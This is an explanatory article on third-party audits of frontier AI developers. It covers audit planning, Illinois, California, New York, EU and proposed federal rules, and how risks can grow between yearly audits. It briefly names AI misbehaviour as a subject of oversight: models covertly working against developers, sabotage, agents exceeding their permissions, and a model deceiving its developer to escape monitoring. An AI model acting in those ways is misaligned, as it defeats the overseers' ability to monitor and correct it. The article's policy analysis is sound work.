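# Third-party audits of frontier AI developers and risks that grow between audits

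## What is a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer?

A third-party audit of a frontier AI developer is an independent check on how a company that builds the most capable AI systems manages their dangers. Auditors from outside the company examine information that the public cannot see, compare it with stated criteria and report a conclusion. Outsiders have inspected listed companies, aircraft makers and food producers for decades. The practice is new in AI, and most of the rules being developed are designed for audits at fixed intervals, usually once a year, with a plan that ranks the risks in advance. Some AI risks may multiply within a year, in which case auditors following a plan made in January can end up focusing on the wrong risks.

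A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Laws define these companies by revenue and by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a detailed proposal for how audits of these companies should work, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to define the frontier by performance, which they think bears more directly on risk. They consider a system to be at the frontier if it trails the best system by no more than a year on a broad set of general tests. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out reviews of this kind themselves.

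Some of the risk arises before any customer uses a model. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, for instance to write code or run experiments, and it often begins before any public release. An outsider who tests only the public product learns nothing about this internal use, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see non-public information.

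A developer's safety framework is its written policy on which risks it tracks, which test results count as thresholds, which safeguards a threshold calls for, and how the company decides. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual procedure in two stages. The developer's staff first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards and test them, and the developer itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

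### Audit, evaluation and verification

People in the field use these three words loosely, and the differences matter for what a reader may conclude from a report.

Verification means confirming that one specific claim is true. A company states how much compute it used to train a model; someone from outside goes through the records and finds that the figure is right, or that it isn't. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might spend three weeks trying to get a model to help with novel cyberattacks and report that they found no evidence it can do so reliably. (Brundage and colleagues stretch "evaluation" to cover measurements of the organisation as well as its models, but the narrower sense keeps the contrast with an audit clear.)

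Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. In one of their examples, the auditors reproduce the company's capability tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure for a particular model. The conclusion is about the company's conduct, so auditors should notice if a developer does well on every evaluation of its models but keeps them on a poorly secured server.

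Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist in December 2025. In the same paper, they count a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR had examined a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. The two statements seem to conflict, but the lowest level probably only just qualifies as auditing, since Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call such work an audit.

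"Outside review" is therefore the safer term for most of what happens now. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in autumn 2026 to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. That could amount to an audit if it had stated criteria and a published conclusion. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This is a different service from an audit, though it may do more for safety than many audits would.

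### Compliance and acceptable risk

Suppose a developer's framework permits release if a model scores below 50 per cent on a test of knowledge about pathogens. The model scores 46, the responsible managers sign off, and the company releases it. An auditor repeats the test, also gets 46, confirms that the managers signed off, and concludes that the company complied with its framework.

A developer can pass a compliance audit and still pose an unacceptable risk. The test may measure general knowledge of microbiology but reveal little about the ability to make a weapon, a flaw the Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to look for. The threshold may be too high. The framework may have no rule for internal deployment, so the company cannot break it by deploying a model internally. A company can also break its own rules without endangering anyone, for example by filing a form late.

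As of 2025, developers' promises of outside scrutiny tended to focus on compliance, though not always. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the companies' published policies, found that Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year but restricted it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, promised annual external audits of compliance and outside expert advice on capabilities and safeguards, and earned the highest mark for external audit, 90 per cent. OpenAI, by contrast, scored 50 per cent because it promised outside checks of its security controls and stress tests of its safeguards, but no audit of whether it followed its framework or assessed risk well.

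Compliance is easier to audit than whether risk is acceptable, because the developer has already written the criteria. To judge acceptable risk, an auditor needs a standard from outside the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors measure a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policy. This helps, but best practice in a young industry may still leave too much risk.

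A finding that staff followed the release procedure in March stays true, but a finding that the model's risk is acceptable can be out of date by June. Users may have found new ways to use the model, or the company may have given it new tools, even though everyone still follows the procedure.

### One audit cycle, step by step

There is no standard manual for auditing AI developers. The closest detailed account of the planning is *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body for people who audit their own employers. The guide applies to outside auditors only by analogy, but they have much the same tasks.

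The auditors begin with a list of everything they could audit, which the profession calls the audit universe. For an AI developer, this list includes models on sale or still in training, versions for particular customers, tools that only staff use, the computing hardware, and the committees that approve releases.

They then score each item for likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, using the evidence they have that day. The IIA's sample criteria for likelihood are how complex a process is and how weak its controls are. Its sample severity scale reaches "catastrophic" at a loss of $25 million, so anyone auditing an AI developer for catastrophic risk would need a different scale.

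The auditors then rank the risks and divide their time accordingly. The figures below are invented. The auditors have 120 working days in total, score each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, and spend two days per point.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Audit days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use a model for cyberattacks | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | 3 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
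| Thieves copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 3 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot | 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) exceed their permissions in internal deployment | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The arithmetic is less objective than it looks. Adding likelihood to severity, as the IIA does in its simplified example, would give the agents in the last row 20 days instead of 10. The IIA also advises giving severity more weight in practice. But most of the outcome depends on the likelihood column, which is a guess for a danger that has hardly been observed yet.

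The auditors then begin fieldwork. For the cyberattack risk, they might repeat the developer's own tests, then attack the model with its safeguards switched off. For theft, they would read access logs and interview the security team. Ten days on the agents gives them time to read the permissions policy, hold a few interviews and check a sample of logs.

Auditors must set an evidence cut-off, the date after which they accept no new evidence. Otherwise, each new model version would require them to collect more, and they would never finish the report. After the cut-off, they draft their findings, let the company correct factual errors, and deliver their conclusion. The time from cut-off to delivery is the reporting lag. Some months later, the auditors check whether the company has fixed the problems they found, and then planning starts for the next audit.

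In a yearly cycle, auditors might score the risks in early January, do fieldwork from March to May, stop collecting evidence on 31 May, report in mid-July and check repairs in October. The reporting lag is then six weeks, and the audit interval, from one audit to the next, is a year. Someone reading the report in December relies on evidence at least six months old, gathered according to risk scores eleven months old. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks", because developers keep changing the models and the software around them.

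### Why auditors plan this way

Auditors need to prioritise the worst risks partly because qualified organisations, money and time are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one costs a million dollars or more. The IIA has audit managers start from 2,080 working hours per employee per year and subtract holidays, training and meetings before they promise anything to the board. An auditor who spreads the remaining hours evenly across all risks will examine the worst ones too superficially to find much.

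Another reason is that readers can compare companies with each other, or this year's results with last year's, if auditors apply the same scale at the same time each year. Reviews of AI models currently allow little such comparison because assessors design their tests differently and technical standards are lacking.

The audited company also benefits from a fixed plan. It must prepare secure rooms or computer environments, free engineers for interviews, and decide who may see trade secrets. Agreeing on the scope and date in advance limits the disruption and makes it harder for either side to change the terms midway. A drawback is that advance notice gives the company time to make its practices look better than they usually are.

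Outside testing in AI already follows the same logic. The Frontier Model Forum suggests basing effort on how close a model currently is to a dangerous threshold: targeted checks of the developer's own work may suffice when the model is far from it, and assessors should add independent tests as the model gets close.

### A rising risk with a low score

When the auditors drew up the table above in January, they gave the risk of an agent exceeding its permissions a likelihood of 1, which was reasonable because nobody had recorded a case. Suppose the company gives its agents wider access to internal systems in April, and near-misses accumulate over the summer. By September, a likelihood of 4 would be reasonable. The score would then be 20, the highest in the table, and the auditors' rule would assign 32 of the 120 days to the agents. But the auditors finished in May, after spending ten days on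 them.

A low score can also perpetuate itself, because an area with little evidence gets a low likelihood score and therefore few audit days, which produce little new evidence for the next round of scoring. The IIA partly remedies this with a scoring factor that adds points to areas nobody has reviewed lately, but an area gets the full points only after four years without review, or three where the possible impact is high. In the guide's sample timetable, auditors visit high-risk areas every 12 to 18 months and low-risk areas every 25 to 36 months or not at all.

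Audits have focused mostly on cyberattacks, biological weapons and theft, and even perfect testing methods would not have changed that. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, which is also a serious problem.

The Institute of Internal Auditors treats an annual risk assessment as the bare minimum, recommends quarterly or continuous revision, and lists volatility and frequency of change among the factors a risk score may reflect. Internal auditors can follow this advice because they work inside the company. If something changes in September, they can rescore the risk and reassign staff the same week. An outside auditor who reported in July, and has only an October check on earlier findings left to do, may have neither the access to notice the change nor the mandate to respond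 to it.

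## Which audits are required or promised, and how often?

As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to undergo regular outside audits, starting in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, no earlier US law required this. California and New York rely on what developers disclose about themselves. In Europe, developers that sign a code of practice agree to let outsiders test their models. Under a bill in Congress, licensed organisations would assess the largest companies at least every six months. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes an external auditor.

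The American laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). In the table, "developer" means a company that has trained such a model.

| Instrument | Who must comply | What an outsider must conclude | Fixed interval | Events that require new work | Who receives the results | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with yearly revenue above $500m | Whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks | Audit every year | None for the auditor; the developer reports new models and incidents | Developer; then state agency, attorney general and public (redacted) | $1m, then $3m per violation | Audits: 1 January 2028 |
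| California SB 53 | Developers with yearly revenue above $500m | No audit | Developer reviews its framework yearly | Developer reports new models, and incidents within 15 days | State and public | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Results and remedies, if a developer chooses an audit | No duty to have an audit | None | Developer that ordered the audit | None for a developer without an audit | Compulsory registration: 1 January 2029 |
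| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | No audit | Developer reviews its framework yearly | Developer reports new models, and incidents within 72 hours | State and public | $1m, then $3m per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | How the model performs in tests for systemic risk | Developer updates reports on its most capable models every six months | Serious incidents; evidence that undermines an earlier risk judgement | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties: August 2025; fines: August 2026 |
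| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Revenue above $50m and AI spending of at least $1bn over 36 months | Whether the developer substantially complied with its own framework | Audit every year | None for the auditor | Developer; then federal officials and public (redacted) | $1m per violation per day | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Revenue above $5bn and AI spending of at least $10bn over 36 months | Whether the developer's framework and practices keep catastrophic risk acceptable | Report at least every six months | A request from the government, or evidence that overturns an earlier finding | Commerce Department and developer at the same time; then public (redacted) | $1m per violation per day | One year after the first auditor gets a licence |
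| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, each of them must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act. A company that passes the threshold later has 90 days to comply. Section 10 sets out what a framework must describe and which reports the developer must publish, so the audit covers those requirements as well as whether the company followed its own framework.

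The auditors may see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the company can require them to read the material on site and forbid them to copy it. They must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, and assess its internal controls in detail. After receiving the report, the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

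The Act sets the audit interval but does not limit how long reporting can take. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor, and the 30 days begin only when the report arrives. A company could arguably hire its first auditor in late 2028 and publish nothing until well into 2029. The auditors must describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed, but they don't have to give a cut-off date for their evidence, so readers may not learn how old it is.

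A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The first fine would be no higher than the cost Brundage and colleagues estimate for a deeper audit, so a company might lose no money by skipping the audit. For companies of this size, bad publicity and the prospect of a stricter law probably matter more than the fine.

Lawyers' summaries differ from the Act's text on when some other duties begin. National Law Review gives January 2028 as the start date for the reports on new models and on safety incidents. The sections on those reports contain no such date, and the Act as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The duty to make these reports therefore seems to begin a year before the first audit.

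### A risk that the framework never named

If a developer's framework covers weapons and cyberattacks but not AI agents that exceed their permissions in internal deployment, an audit against the framework alone would find nothing wrong.

An Illinois auditor could do somewhat better. Section 10 requires a framework to describe ten matters, including how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, which covers the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The Act also defines catastrophic risk to include a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The auditor could therefore report the complete omission as a deviation from the law.

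However, the company can fix that omission by adding a paragraph. The Act requires it to describe its approach and follow that description, but leaves the quality of the approach up to the company. If the new paragraph promises a yearly review of the agents' permissions, the auditor confirms that the review took place. An auditor who thinks a yearly review is far too infrequent could perhaps object in the assessment of internal controls. But the recommendations that the Act calls for concern the company's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", not whether the danger is under control.

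The Act does not cover some risks. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if the risk is foreseeable and material, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. If AI agents committed a thousand thefts of $5 million each, the total would be $5 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold, and the auditor could correctly give the company a clean report.

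The penalties also encourage vague frameworks, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own. Its lawyers therefore have reason to remove precise promises such as "we test every new version within five days", which leaves auditors with less to check. The requirement to publish the framework works against this because journalists and rival companies can see how little it promises, although they cannot impose fines.

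### The other state laws and the European code

DLA Piper (2026) found the laws of Illinois, California and New York very similar in scope and substance, except in their treatment of audits. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework, report on new models, and send the state their catastrophic risk assessments and safety incident reports. Developers must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

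New York's RAISE Act has the same basic design, but legal commentators give conflicting accounts of its thresholds. The law firm Skadden, in a comparison republished by Mondaq, says the act covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing and defines a catastrophe as at least 100 casualties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes the Illinois definitions and thresholds as closely tracking New York's amended act. Skadden's figures probably come from the act before the legislature amended it in March 2026.

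California has also begun to regulate auditors, which no other state has done. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws to do so on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations" that meet further conditions. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to have an audit, but an audit can reduce their legal liability if an AI system does harm.

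California's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. The Illinois Act bars financial interests between auditor and developer, and payment that depends on the result. California's registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Because so few people are qualified, these rules could make auditors harder to find. For example, an organisation that helped a developer design its safety tests might be unable to audit them a few months later.

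The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and signing the code is the simplest way to show compliance with the act. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, which include help with weapons and loss of control. A developer can go without these evaluators if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer can also satisfy the code without any outsider auditing how the company runs. The code makes developers look again sooner than Illinois does. A signatory updates its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and earlier if it has reason to think that its case for a model's safety no longer holds.

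According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), signatories of the White House Accord promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no penalty for breaking these promises, and doing so is not illegal.

### The bill in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill sets out different audits for two sizes of company.

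Large developers would hire a third party once a year to audit compliance. Most of the wording matches the Illinois Act, but the auditor would check the company only against its own framework, rather than against all of section 10 as in Illinois. This audit would therefore be weaker than the Illinois one for any risk the framework doesn't name.

Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. Its assessors should look for unnamed risks, and the bill expressly includes risks from internal use. They would decide how often to report based on how severe the risks are and how fast they change, with at most six months between reports. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier draft that required assessments twice a year, plus extra ones whenever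 the responsible federal official asked.

Suppose that, in an ordinary cycle, the assessors deliver their report on 30 June. It goes to both the Commerce Department and the company that day, so the company cannot negotiate the wording before the government sees it. By 14 July, the company must write down what it will do about the recommendations. The assessors then have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By 30 July, the company must send the department its response with that opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

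The bill also has a faster procedure for cases where new information convinces the assessors that an earlier finding of acceptable risk no longer holds. They then have seven days to send a supplemental report. If they reach that view on 10 April, the government and the company get the report by 17 April, the company replies by 24 April, the assessors give their opinion by 1 May, and the department receives the company's formal response by 8 May. If the assessors think that catastrophe is imminent, they must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's use or development.

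These deadlines run from the day the assessors reach a conclusion. If the company widened its agents' access on 1 February and nobody told the assessors until April, the seven days would start in April. The bill calls for "ongoing assessment" and gives assessors timely access to records, staff and systems on request, but they have to know what to request. Busy assessors could easily learn of such a change only while preparing their half-yearly report.

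The department would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and a very large developer would have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor. If both took the full time, the first contract would come about 18 months after enactment, or later if licensing was slow, and the first report could take another six months.

### The calendar and events

In Illinois, audits follow a fixed schedule. A new model, a framework change or a safety incident can create duties for the developer, but doesn't require another audit. The developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model no later than the day it deploys the model. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or to the appropriate authorities within 24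 hours if people are in imminent danger.

Some important changes do not count as events in this sense. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer could finish a much more capable model in February, let its own agents run on it until November, and owe no report on it in the meantime. The state would learn of the model, if at all, through the summaries of internal risk assessments that developers send every three months or on another schedule they propose. The developer's own framework also describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The FRONTIER Act would give that decision to the Commerce Department, which would have to publish criteria.

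The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrower than it sounds. In Illinois, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that hurts no one would not by itself trigger the 72-hour rule. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even without an injury if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both theft and loss of control.

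Under that bill, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification. An official would have to read the incident report and decide to act, since no incident would trigger an assessment automatically. But the department could at least send auditors back between scheduled reports, whereas the Illinois attorney general can only read the last report and wait for the next.

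### Should audits wait for standards?

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, objected to the Illinois bill because auditors would make subjective judgements without national standards. The objection has merit because the Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which cover matters such as evidence and independence but don't specify how many days an expert should spend trying to break a model's safeguards before the auditor accepts that they work. Two competent auditors could also disagree on whether a company "substantially complied". If the company's framework promises a prompt review of near-misses and the reviews take three weeks, one auditor might call that a material deviation and another might not mention it.

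In public, the bill's sponsors mainly argued that it was urgent. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen compared AI to the "Wild Wild West" and wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". This argument supports acting early but contains no criteria for auditors to apply. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0.

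Illinois's compliance audits deal mostly with matters of record, such as whether the company published a report on time, so TechNet's objection has less force against them than against the FRONTIER Act's assessments of very large developers. Under the bill, risk is acceptable if the safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An assessor would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. No auditing standard exists for that comparison, and it is hard to imagine one that would make it objective. The definition also permits more risk in a more useful model.

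Supporters of the bill see the lack of a fixed method as an advantage. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, would rather license assessors than write technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices will change. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, expects licensed organisations to compete and improve their methods, and the government to revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice. Under the bill, each applicant for a licence must submit its tests and metrics for approval and explain how it will keep them up to date. The department can withdraw a licence if technology has made its holder's methods obsolete.

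But competition could have the opposite effect. The developer chooses its assessor and presumably pays it, so an assessor may win more business by being agreeable than by being thorough. Losing a licence after a catastrophe is a severe punishment, but it comes too late, and the bill makes licensed assessors immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

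Many evaluators agree with TechNet that standards are missing, and they want someone to write them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, and that nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement in favour of independent evaluations. The first audits in Illinois are due almost 18 months after the law was signed, which is enough time to draft at least common rules on evidence, access and reporting. Waiting until everyone agrees on how to measure catastrophic risk could take much longer, and the companies would face no compulsory audit in the meantime.

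### What changed between October and December 2026

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to implement the two laws on auditors sooner, bringing some deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked four experts whether California should require embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for an extended period, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit.

In recommendations published on 18 November, the experts call on the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This is the closest the published summary comes to recommending embedded evaluators. Outsiders could do such testing from an office inside the company or through repeated visits, and the choice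 would greatly affect how soon they noticed a change. Either arrangement would bring them in far more often than a yearly audit.

The group was more definite about who may audit. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, it recommends that California license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. It also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that developers no longer choose their own. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and officials could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

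These proposals are not yet binding. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027. If the legislature follows the experts' recommendations, California would go from requiring no audits to having stricter requirements than Illinois, possibly before Illinois receives its first report.

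The FRONTIER Act has moved more slowly, and its future depends on a new Congress. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach the House floor in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI also came out in favour of the audit requirement in September, but did not endorse the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November elections.

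*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, whereas in September her office had expected the bill to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

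A bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Illinois has already prepared for a federal law. Its Act lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, if the state has designated those rules and they include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own.

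## How much can a risk grow between two audits?

How much a risk can grow between two audits depends on the audit interval, the reporting lag and the risk's doubling time. If auditors come once a year, as Illinois will require, and take three months to report, a risk that doubles every four months can grow more than thirteenfold between one audit and the next audit's report. It is hard to know whether any AI risk doubles that fast, because the published doubling times describe what AI models can do, mostly in software and cybersecurity, and harm may grow faster or slower than those capabilities.

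### The growth formula

Let T be the audit interval, L the reporting lag and d the doubling time, all in months. On the day the auditors deliver their report, the newest evidence in it is L months old. Readers then rely on that report until the next one arrives T months later, when the evidence is T + L months old. By then, a quantity that doubles every d months has grown by a factor of

2^((T + L)/d)

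With T = 12, L = 3 and d = 4, the risk doubles 15/4 = 3.75 times, so it grows by a factor of 2^3.75, or about 13.5. It has already grown 1.7-fold when the report arrives, and over the following year it averages 5.7 times the level the auditors saw. The table gives the worst case for other schedules.

| Audit interval and reporting lag | Risk doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
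|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, lag of 3 | 32 times | 13.5 times | 3.7 times |
| 6 months, lag of 1 | 5.0 times | 3.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 months, lag of 3 | 4.0 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 months, lag of 1 | 2.5 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |

To keep growth within a chosen factor G, T + L must not exceed d × log₂(G), where log₂(G) is the number of doublings that make up G. If the risk doubles every four months and the limit is one doubling, the interval and the lag can total at most four months. Auditors who need three months to report would have to deliver a new report every month. Auditors who need five months could not stay within the limit even if they delivered a report every day, because the risk would have grown 2.4-fold by the time each report arrived.

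A month of drafting or legal review therefore lets a risk grow as much as an extra month between audits would. In Illinois, the 30 days allowed for publication can raise the worst case for the public from 13.5 to about 16.

### A small risk overtakes a large one

Suppose that in January auditors give one risk a score of 4 and another a score of 20. The smaller risk doubles every four months and the larger one stays constant. The smaller risk reaches 20 after 4 × log₂(5) ≈ 9.3 months, in early October, and 32 by the end of December. At two days per point, as in the invented audit plan above, the auditors have set aside 8 days for the growing risk and 40 for the constant one, and they will not rank the risks again until the next January. With these starting scores, the smaller risk overtakes the larger one within the year if its doubling time is below about 5.2 months.

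This example takes the scores literally, so a likelihood of 4 means twice the probability of a likelihood of 2. If each step on the scale instead meant ten times the probability, a risk that doubles every four months would need about 13 months to climb one step, so it could grow eightfold in a year while its score stayed the same. Auditors using such a scale could rescore the risk every quarter and still see no reason to change their plan.

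Growth also shifts expected harm towards the end of the year. Suppose the hazard, meaning the chance of harm in a given month, doubles every four months while the damage per incident stays the same. Expected harm in the three thirds of the year is then in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so about 57 per cent of it falls in the last four months, compared with a third if the hazard were constant. With the 31 May cut-off from the yearly cycle above, about 80 per cent of that year's expected harm would come too late for the auditors' report, compared with 58 per cent under a constant hazard.

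### How fast AI capabilities double

The best-known measurements come from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours on its own.

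METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January and recalculated the trend. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some of that apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, because the old set gave 109 days for the period since 2024. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

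Estimates of a single model's time horizon are very noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The growth rate seems more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A stable doubling time is enough for the growth formula, but it won't help an auditor decide whether a model has crossed a particular threshold. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, a bias the reanalysis couldn't test.

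For cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a stricter horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above the trend, and AISI did not know whether they marked a new trend. When it applied its 80 per cent standard to METR's software data, it got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview included.

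METR published new results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's time horizon is the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached roughly a working week. That pace applies to tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

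The estimated growth between audits depends heavily on which of these figures is used. The last column shows how much each measured quantity would grow with yearly audits and a three-month lag.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software, since 2019 | 6.5 months | 5 times |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 11 times |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 2.9 months | 36 times |
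| AISI, cyber, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 3.7 times |
| AISI, cyber, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 9 times |
| METR's November 2026 update, as Faisal relays it | 3.6 months | 18 times |

Four months is a reasonable working estimate of the doubling time for software and cyber tasks. These measurements don't provide a doubling time for theft of model weights, agents that exceed their permissions, or help with biological weapons.

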